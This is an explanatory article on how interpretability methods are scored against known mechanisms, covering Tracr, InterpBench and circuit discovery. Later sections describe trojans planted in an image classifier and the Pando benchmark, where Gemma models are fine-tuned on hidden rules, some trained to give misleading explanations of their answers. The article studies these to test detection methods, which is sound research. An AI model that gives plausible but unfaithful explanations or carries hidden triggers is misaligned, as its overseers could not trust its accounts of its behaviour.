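# Ground truth for judging interpretability methods: known mechanisms and human preference labels

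## What an interpretability claim is checked against

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers don't choose these numbers themselves, so they can inspect every one and still not know how the network works. Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the values that each layer produces for a particular input, and use them to make claims such as "this part of the network tracks whether the text is French".

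Statements like that can be wrong. To check them, researchers need a reference, also called ground truth, which is an answer they trust in advance and score the method's output against. Nobody has one for most networks. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging explanations, and they attribute the poor reliability of many such metrics largely to the lack of an outside reference. They compare this to clustering, where an algorithm sorts data into groups and nobody knows the correct grouping.

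Researchers check interpretability claims against several kinds of ground truth. Some build a known circuit or rule into a network, and some compare their findings with established biology. Others use human judgement, either people's preferences between a model's outputs or their ratings of the explanations. How much a good score proves depends heavily on which of these it was measured against.

### A claim that can fail

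A typical interpretability claim is "this feature detects X". A feature is a direction or a single unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. One description was "days of the week".

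In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read a description of a neuron as the claim that it activates on all strings that fit the description and on no others. The claim is false if the neuron stays silent on a string that fits or activates on one that doesn't. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did both. It responded in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evening, but it ignored "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries and activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

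Other descriptions also matched their neurons poorly. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions from those that scored at least 0.8 on the original quality test, a group covering roughly the top 0.6% of all neurons. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings the neurons responded to. Within this group, a higher score on the original test did not go with a better match (the correlation was −0.1).

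The original test was lenient because it compared predicted with real activations on ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about half a percent.

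Someone who says that a neuron "detects" days of the week usually means that the network uses the neuron for that purpose, not just that the neuron responds to them. Huang and colleagues also tested this, using sentences whose continuation depends on the concept. To illustrate the method, they describe running the model on "The year after 2023 is" while giving the neuron the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The actual experiments covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons picked out by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, with numbers as the one partial exception. Neurons chosen simply because their activity tracked the relevant words did far better. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer. This is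 strong evidence against the descriptions but not a refutation, since some untried task might still have worked. The single neuron may also be the wrong unit to describe, as Huang and colleagues suspect.

### The tools and the scores

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for features spread across several neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the original activations from them. It learns the dictionary without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Accurate rebuilding shows that the dictionary describes the activations well, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that another dictionary might do equally well.

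A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property they have already named, such as "is in French", from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a probe can also fail when the information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that stores two rare features on a single number line, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear probe recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, while a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of it.

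Attribution gives each input or component a score for how much it contributed to an output. A common way to compute the score is to remove the part and measure how much the output changes. If a classifier's score for "heron" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the beak is removed from a picture, the beak's attribution score is 0.6. Ablation applies the same test to a component inside the network, by removing it or setting its activation to zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn the result into a necessity score, the share of performance that is lost. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the component's necessity score is 0.75.

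Activation patching tests a component's causal role by replacing its activation with the one it had on another input, as in the example with the years. The usual score is the fraction of the difference in output between the two inputs that the patch recovers. Say the model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 on the original input and 0.9 on the other. If patching one component raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, it has recovered 0.6 of a possible 0.8, or 75%.

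AUROC is a common summary score that measures ranking. It is the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose a probe for French gives two French sentences 0.9 and 0.4, and three English sentences 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The French sentence scores higher in five of the six French–English pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

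F1 scores yes-or-no answers as the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision P (the share of a method's positive answers that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases that it finds). If a description covers ten strings and the neuron responds to eight of them, precision is 0.8. If the neuron also responds to 24 strings that the description leaves out, recall is 8/32, or 0.25. F1 is then 0.38, well below the ordinary average of 0.53, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number. The mean F1 for the GPT-4 descriptions was 0.56. A method's result counts as evidence only if it beats a simpler procedure, called a baseline. The baseline here paired descriptions with random neurons and scored zero.

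### Four kinds of claim

People make at least four kinds of claim about a model's internals, and they often use evidence for one kind to support another.

Some claims are about where in the network something happens. These often name a circuit, the set of components and connections that carry out a task. The usual evidence is ablation and patching. If removing a circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, Joshi and colleagues would accept that the removal has this effect, but not yet that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

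Claims about meaning concern what a feature stands for. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and must give "the doctor" a gender. One neuron makes the translation masculine. In the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might stand for "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can show which. The difference matters because the system infers gender from profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor". Ablation would not settle the question either, because setting a neuron to zero shows whether the model relies on it, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes, but not whether its description is correct.

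A claim about the algorithm goes further and describes the steps by which the model gets its answer. For example, a language model adding two-digit numbers might work out whether the units produce a carry and use that as a separate step, as a schoolchild would. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this on the language model Llama. Patching between pairs of sums at first seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. In those pairs, however, the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together. With random pairs, where the carry and the output were independent, the apparent match with the carry failed completely, so the patching had probably moved the tens digit instead. Models that people understand fairly well can also share an algorithm but run it in different places. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in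 Transformers* (2024) reports the same algorithm in all 29 of the accurate addition models it covers, implemented in different ways.

Other claims are about how the model will behave on new inputs. These are the easiest to score, because researchers can run the model on those inputs and check. *Pando* (2026), for example, uses models that follow a known decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) and tests whether a method improves predictions of their behaviour on held-out inputs. But a wrong explanation can still produce correct predictions, so accurate predictions are only weak evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm.

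Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests, to show how easily one kind of claim can be mistaken for another. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, then the intervention works on the tested prompts. Neither finding establishes that these activations are the refusal mechanism or guarantees anything about a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal. Shi and colleagues divide such claims more finely, into six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can read a property from the activations, and the highest requires an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to.

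### What the reference is about

The references that interpretability claims are checked against vary in quality and in what they describe. A reference may describe the model's own computation, a mechanism in the outside world, or a human judgement.

Claims about the model are easy to confuse with claims about the world, because a good model usually reflects something real. Suppose a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays has learned to use the hospital's marker in the corner of the image. An explanation that identifies the marker describes the model correctly but doesn't help anyone understand pneumonia. For this reason, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the model's behaviour as their ground truth, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) point out that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, so experts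 who use explanations need to check them separately against what they know of the subject. Biological annotations, such as a database of known sites on proteins, are a reference for claims about the world.

Biological terms are used in three ways here. Some refer to real biology, as with the proteins. "Model organism" is borrowed from the laboratory and means a model trained to have a chosen property so that researchers can test methods on it. Other uses are purely metaphorical. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, presents findings of this sort as "AI biology".

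The term "human preference labels" is equally ambiguous. Strictly, a preference label records which of two model outputs a person preferred. Developers use large sets of these labels to train reward models, which score outputs as people would. Some writers also use the term for people's ratings of explanations. Labels on outputs contain no information about explanations, while ratings of explanations record the opinions of readers who usually have no access to what the model computed.

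### Faithfulness and plausibility

The field's most important distinction is between faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a system that has an extra component, trained on reasons written by people, that writes a reason for each decision. Suppose such a system rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, and the component learned from loan officers' notes. It may well write that her debts are too high for her income. That explanation is convincing because loan officers write such sentences, but nothing ties it to the postcode. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all when explanations have legal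 consequences.

Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers compare the words that a model highlights with the words that people highlighted, or they ask people directly, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Barez and colleagues warn that this difference in ease of measurement rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

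A study with human participants can test an explanation against the model's behaviour rather than measure its plausibility. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly when they have the explanation. If accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, the explanation scores 15 percentage points.

### Four tests of a reference

To deserve trust, a reference should first be independent of the method it judges. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark that was tailored to LIME, a popular attribution method, and that assumed LIME's explanations to be correct. Complete independence is hard to get. Their own framework removes parts of synthetic inputs and treats the change in the model's output as the true importance of each part, which is close to how many attribution methods compute their scores. Synthetic data do make the removal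 clean, since a bird can be drawn without its wings and leave no hole in the picture.

A reference must also concern the property claimed, as Shi and colleagues ask of claims about features. Much published testing does not meet this requirement. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) reviews tests that had been accepted as measures of faithfulness and finds that they examine only the model's outputs. They can show whether those outputs agree with one another, but a claim of faithfulness is about the computation that produced them.

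There also has to be a determinate answer. Human preferences may not provide one, since two people can prefer different things without either being mistaken. Claims about where a model carries out a behaviour can have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares the conclusions that different defensible analyses reach about one model on one task. The most common conclusion, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour was located in a widely spread set of components in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it was located in a few components in the late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time, and 39.5% of the time when the only choice was between two broad classes. If competent analysts can reach either answer, "early layers" is a poor standard for judging a new method.

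Finally, the reference should be complete enough that a finding with no match in it can be counted as an error. A feature that matches nothing in a protein database may be noise, or it may have picked up a site that no biologist has recorded yet. Circuits that researchers found in ordinary models have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues estimate that such a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, so a component that a new method adds to it could be an error or could account for some of the unexplained variance. The surest way to know what belongs in the reference is to build the network around a chosen circuit, provided that the finished network uses that circuit and nothing else.

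## Networks built to contain a known circuit

Before today's language models existed, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a machine that people already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it loaded Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They also knew the correct explanation of how the chip works, which computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out on numbers held in registers. Its arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

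In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, which is ablation applied to hardware. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others. The transistors make up simple parts such as adders, and a game fails if it needs the affected part while loading. A researcher who didn't know the chip might wrongly conclude that one of the 385 was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

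Their other methods also found real patterns but missed the computation. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly connected with brightness. Another method tested whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals, some of the six matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

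Jonas and Kording judged their results by eye against a textbook description, and they studied a chip, which differs from a neural network in many ways. To score an interpretability method, researchers need a network in which every component already has a correct label.

### A program compiled into a network

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built such networks in *Tracr* with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Every layer reads from this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Attention layers, each made up of one or more units called heads, move information between positions. They alternate with MLP layers, which process each position separately.

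Tracr programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages values across them becomes an attention head.

The main example in *Tracr* calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program first sets a variable, `is_x`, to 1 for each token that is an "x" and 0 for every other token. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones and averages `is_x` over them.

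The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations. It lists the values each variable can take, translates each operation into its own block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that no block runs before its inputs are ready. It then gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and writes out the weights without any training.

On the input "x a c x", the finished network works as follows.

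| Position | Token | `is_x`, from the first MLP layer | Positions that the second attention layer averages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1–2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1–3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1–4 | 1/2 |

At position 3, for example, the attention head gives each of the first three tokens a weight of almost exactly one third. It multiplies these weights by the marks 1, 0 and 0 and adds the results to get 1/3. The network's first attention layer and last MLP layer do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate. Of the 14 numbers at each position, 12 describe the input and the other two hold `is_x` and the output.

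The compiled network can therefore be used to check claims about location, meaning and algorithm together. It can also show where a method misleads. For example, a probe for "this token is an x" would succeed before the first MLP layer has run, because the description of the input already contains that information. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the network had already computed `is_x`.

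### Why compiled networks are too easy

Unlike in a trained network, most weights in a compiled network are zero. Each variable also has its own place in the residual stream, so a researcher can read the variables by looking at one number at a time. Trained networks appear to pack many features into the same numbers, an arrangement called superposition. Language models also produce probabilities over the next token, which RASP cannot express. A method might do well on a compiled network by relying on its tidy structure, so Lindner and colleagues treat success there as a minimum requirement. They add that a method could also fail unfairly if it relies on something that only trained networks have.

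*Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability* tried to make its networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. It froze the original weights and trained a single matrix to compress the stream while reproducing both the final output and the output of every layer. For the program that counts x's, six dimensions worked as well as 14. With eight, the matrix mostly represented `is_x` and the output separately, and dropped the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need.

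For a program that sorts numbers, by contrast, the compressed network sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original network recorded where each number should go by filling one of several slots, while the compressed one seems to have used a single value whose size gives the position. Compression was only a modest step towards realism, but it changed the internals enough that the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly, which made them a less certain reference.

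### Training a network around a circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used compiled networks only as blueprints and trained new transformers to follow them. Of the 86 small transformers in their collection, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, more than most of the programs need, so some heads should be unused.

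The training builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It uses activation patching as a training signal. Researchers first assign each variable V in the program to a set of components A(V) in the network. They then draw two inputs, a base b and a source s. In the program, they run b but give V the value it has on s. In the network, they run b and give the components A(V) the activations they have on s. The two outputs should agree. With P for the program and N for the network, the loss to minimise is

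IIT loss = Σ Loss( P(b, V←s), N(b, A(V)←s) ).

Suppose the x-counting program has the base input "x a" and the source input "a a". Replacing the base's `is_x` values with the source's changes the program's output from 1, 1/2 to 0, 0. The network must also produce 0, 0 when researchers patch the components assigned to `is_x` in the same way. A network that computes the right answers in some other way would fail this test.

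A behaviour loss checks that the network also gives the correct answer y(b) when nobody intervenes:

Behaviour loss = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b) ).

Neither term tests the components that have no assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The circuit node could hold 3x while the other two hold x and −x, and the output could be the sum of all three plus 2. The extra nodes cancel out, so every answer is right. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, patching the circuit node gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the program requires. But patching the node that holds x gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, when the right answer for the base is 5. A node outside the supposed circuit therefore affects the output, even though the IIT loss is zero.

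Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a term for this. It patches a component U that has no assigned variable and requires the output to stay correct:

Strictness loss = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b, U←s) ).

Rohan Gupta explains on his web page about *InterpBench* why the gap was easy to overlook. Geiger and colleagues had argued that an IIT loss of zero makes the program a valid abstraction of the network. This is true under their definition, but that definition leaves out interventions on unassigned components.

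Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it passed every patching test of both kinds on held-out inputs. For most of the later models, they changed the strictness term to patch a random half of the unassigned components together, because if training patches only one component at a time, the others can learn to act as backups.

### Whether the planted circuit is the whole circuit

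A planted circuit is a good reference only if the network uses nothing else. With interchange intervention training (IIT) alone, many components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With strict IIT (SIIT), replacing these components' activations with those from another input almost never changed the answer. The largest effect outside the circuit was 9%, in the x-counting model. Replacing a component's activation with its average gave similar results.

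In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed the answer 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues point out that many researchers consider this method, called zero ablation, unreliable because zero may be a value that a component never takes. They also concede that the result may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true".

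A harsher test replaces all activations outside the circuit with their averages at once. The models that sort inputs into classes kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, but the bracket model fell to 52.5% and the x-counting model to zero. Those two models output a number, and Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. When they allowed an error of 0.25, the x-counting model reached 84%, but that is a very generous allowance for a fraction between 0 and 1. They suggest that changing so many activations together puts the network into states that never occurred in training, which is plausible. Still, the circuit explains this network well under the kind of patching used in training, and much less well under other kinds.

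The gain in realism is clearer. Gupta and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the weights of the x-counting models with those of an ordinarily trained network. The divergence was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. It was slightly lower for the IIT model, at 0.12, so SIIT's stricter training may have made the weights a little less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim.

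### How circuit-discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to test five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output and cuts each connection whose removal has little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients, smooths these estimates. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off either whole components (nodes) or individual connections (edges).

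Each method has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps, so its score is the AUROC across all settings, with the planted circuit as ground truth. ACDC did best overall.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |

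The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both forms of subnetwork probing. For the version that works on connections, the difference is statistically significant but small, since 0.541 is close to 0.5, which would be a coin toss. They also describe EAP with integrated gradients as being as good as ACDC, but their test doesn't establish this, because sixteen models may be too few to reveal a small difference.

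In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on a few tasks, including Tracr models and circuits that people had found by hand, and found that they performed about equally well. But on the SIIT models, ACDC clearly outperformed the node version of subnetwork probing. On a model that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, however, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

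Some of ACDC's lead may come from how the models were trained. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, and the gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because training continued until every patching test succeeded. Models with larger gradients might produce a different ranking.

Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the Tracr and SIIT versions of the models. ACDC's AUROC was the same or higher on the Tracr version in almost all cases for finding components, and in all but five cases for finding connections. This supports the suspicion that compiled networks are too easy a test.

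Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model won't find it in a large one. The small gradients weaken that argument, as does Lindner and colleagues' point about methods that rely on properties only ordinary networks have. Failure on InterpBench is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method will fail elsewhere. Success is also limited evidence, because each model performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because such models contain too few features to test them.

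Gupta later judged the work much more harshly on his web page, calling it elegant but "completely useless", mainly because it doesn't scale. Getting it to work even on Tracr programs took a long time, and the number of interventions to train on grows exponentially if researchers try to cover every combination of components. The method is far from able to handle the models that people most want to understand, and others have already trained those models.

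### Ordinary models, where nobody knows the circuit

Before researchers built networks with planted circuits, they usually used circuits worked out by hand as a substitute for ground truth. The best-known one, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023, is in GPT-2 small. It handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the name that isn't repeated.

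Gupta and colleagues checked this GPT-2 circuit by patching each component on 10,000 prompts. Patching a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some components outside had more effect than some inside. Patching the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied that layer, so it has no clear label. If a new method included it in the circuit, that would be scored as a mistake against the hand-made reference, although the reference is probably wrong to leave it out. Gupta and colleagues also trained a small model to follow a simplified version of the circuit. In that model, patching components inside the circuit changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, and patching those outside changed it at most 0.1% of the time.

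Researchers can also score a proposed circuit without labels, by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. As with activation patching, the score is a recovered share, here of the performance gap between the full model and one with everything ablated. Circuit researchers often call this share faithfulness, although it covers only one aspect of what the model computes. The evaluation must also account for the circuit's size, because the whole network would recover 100% without explaining anything.

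Claims about where a model stores a variable need a different score. Researchers name the variable in advance, such as the carry in addition, and use an interpretability method to locate it in the model. They then patch the activations at that location from one input into a run on another, and count how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The IIT loss uses the same comparison to train a model, while here it tests a finished one.

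*MIB*, published in April 2025, uses interventions to compare methods on ordinary language models. Its results support earlier findings that attribution methods are useful, but cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a way to isolate variables that researchers have named in advance. The result for attribution methods is compatible with those from InterpBench, where plain EAP did poorly but EAP with integrated gradients, also an attribution method, did well. The MIB team plans to keep adding methods, so these rankings may change.

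Scoring by intervention does not require a trusted reference circuit. But it measures whether a circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and more than one circuit can be sufficient.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

This is the problem of identifiability, where the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. It arises even for a function as simple as XOR, which takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One program for XOR computes the OR and the AND of the inputs, and outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

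| Inputs | OR | AND | Only first | Only second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs agree on all four possible inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but inspecting a network's hidden units can. If a network has two hidden units whose values match the OR and AND columns, that rules out the second program.

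But a third program, which counts the ones and outputs 1 if the count is odd, fits the same two units. The units also hold this count, as 0, 0 for none, 1, 0 for one and 1, 1 for two. If a researcher patches both units together from another input, the output always matches the counting program's prediction. Patching only one unit can't refute the program, because it makes no prediction for a change to only part of the count. Counting and "OR but not AND" could fairly be called two descriptions of the same computation, but they suggest different things about a larger network. With three inputs that are all 1, counting gives 1, while "OR but not AND" gives 0.

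The location of a circuit can be just as ambiguous. For example, a network could compute XOR twice, in components A and B, and output 1 if either of them holds 1. Each component gets every answer right when the other is set to zero, so two circuits with no component in common each recover 100% of the performance. But a researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the output never changes. Patching in a component's value from another input would instead show that both belong to the circuit. If the right output is 0 and the patched value is 1, the output becomes 1, which happens for each component in 4 of the 16 possible pairs of inputs.

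If a compiler had produced this network, its ground-truth label would list both copies. A method that returned only A would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, even though A works perfectly on its own. Leaving out the other copy is an error if the claim is that A is the whole circuit for this behaviour, but not if the claim is only that A is enough to produce it.

Planting a circuit in a network provides ground truth only at the level of detail that the training controlled. In InterpBench that level is the whole attention head. A head computes which positions to attend to and then what to copy from them, and Gupta and colleagues note that their models may solve a task through either step or a mixture of both. They therefore score whole heads. The "true circuit" of an InterpBench model is true for whole components, on the inputs of its task and under patches from other inputs.

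For an ordinary model, a researcher could in principle list every circuit that works and accept any of them as correct, but the number of candidates doubles with each component. The InterpBench model of the Mary and John task has 24 heads and 6 MLP layers, which gives 2³⁰ candidates, or about a billion. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ candidates, too many to check.

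## Language models trained to follow a hidden rule

Training a large model around a chosen circuit is impractical, but training one to behave in a chosen way is fairly easy. Many researchers therefore fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it a little further, until it follows a secret rule, without specifying how the network should carry out that rule. An investigator who doesn't know the rule, either a person or another language model, then tries to recover it with the help of an interpretability method, and the rule serves as the ground truth for checking the answer. If investigators do better with the method than without it, the method has probably given them information about the model.

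### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier test of this kind on images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, they planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan is a hidden link between a trigger in the input and a wrong answer. For example, when they pasted a smiley emoji into a photograph, the network labeled it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Some triggers were textures applied to the whole image, and others were ordinary objects. The network labeled photographs containing a fork "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

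Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on the pasted triggers, using pictures that already contained the trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't have. They measured how well each tool's pixel scores correlated with the true position of the patch, and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, beat the edge detector consistently. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. An edge detector would draw the same map for a network with no trojan, so if a tool can't beat it, the test provides no evidence that the tool's maps depend on the network.

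They also tested nine tools that need no pictures of the trigger and instead generate images that push the network towards a given answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine together. People judged the images, but training had fixed the right answer, so the test did not reward images that were merely convincing.

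### A decision tree inside Gemma

*Pando*, a benchmark from April 2026, applies the idea to language models. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fine-tuned on randomly drawn rules. Each copy makes yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or violating a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. Each rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4. In a tree of depth 3, every path from the top to an answer tests the same three fields, and the other seven don't affect the answer.

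In the team's example, the rule for violating the safety policy uses the level of oversight, logging and estimated risk. One input describes a deployed system with low oversight, logging off and a risk of 90 out of 100. The user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22, and the request has a complexity of 85. Because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70, the tree's answer is yes. It would still be yes if the user were authorised.

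The team trained the models in three ways, which differ only in the explanation that follows the answer.

| Training | Explanation for this input |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70 |
| None | None |
| Misleading | The user is unauthorised, complexity is above 80 and trust is below 50 |

Everything in a misleading explanation is true of the input, but none of it affects the answer. The team produced these explanations by drawing a second tree over entirely different fields.

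Each model saw 100,000 training examples, worded in about 1,000 different ways, and the team kept only models that matched the rule on more than 95% of new inputs. For the test, the team collected a model's answers to 100 inputs and chose ten at random. GPT-5.1 received those ten inputs and answers, in most cases with one tool's output on the same ten, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs, and the accuracy is the share it predicted correctly.

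A second score, F1, measures how accurately GPT-5.1 named the fields. For example, if it named logging and risk but missed oversight, precision would be 1, recall 2/3 and F1 0.8.

### When the model can simply be asked

The three kinds of training deal with what *Pando* calls the elicitation confounder. If an investigator recovers a model's secret rule with a sparse autoencoder, but the model would have revealed the rule in reply to a well-chosen prompt, the autoencoder may have added nothing. A white-box tool, which looks inside the model, deserves credit only for what black-box access to inputs and outputs could not provide. Investigators can often get an explanation by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "yes, because", and letting the model continue.

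*Pando* puts a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the ten inputs and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If a faithful explanation already determines the answer, no uncertainty remains and the tool can add nothing. If W carries 0.02 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

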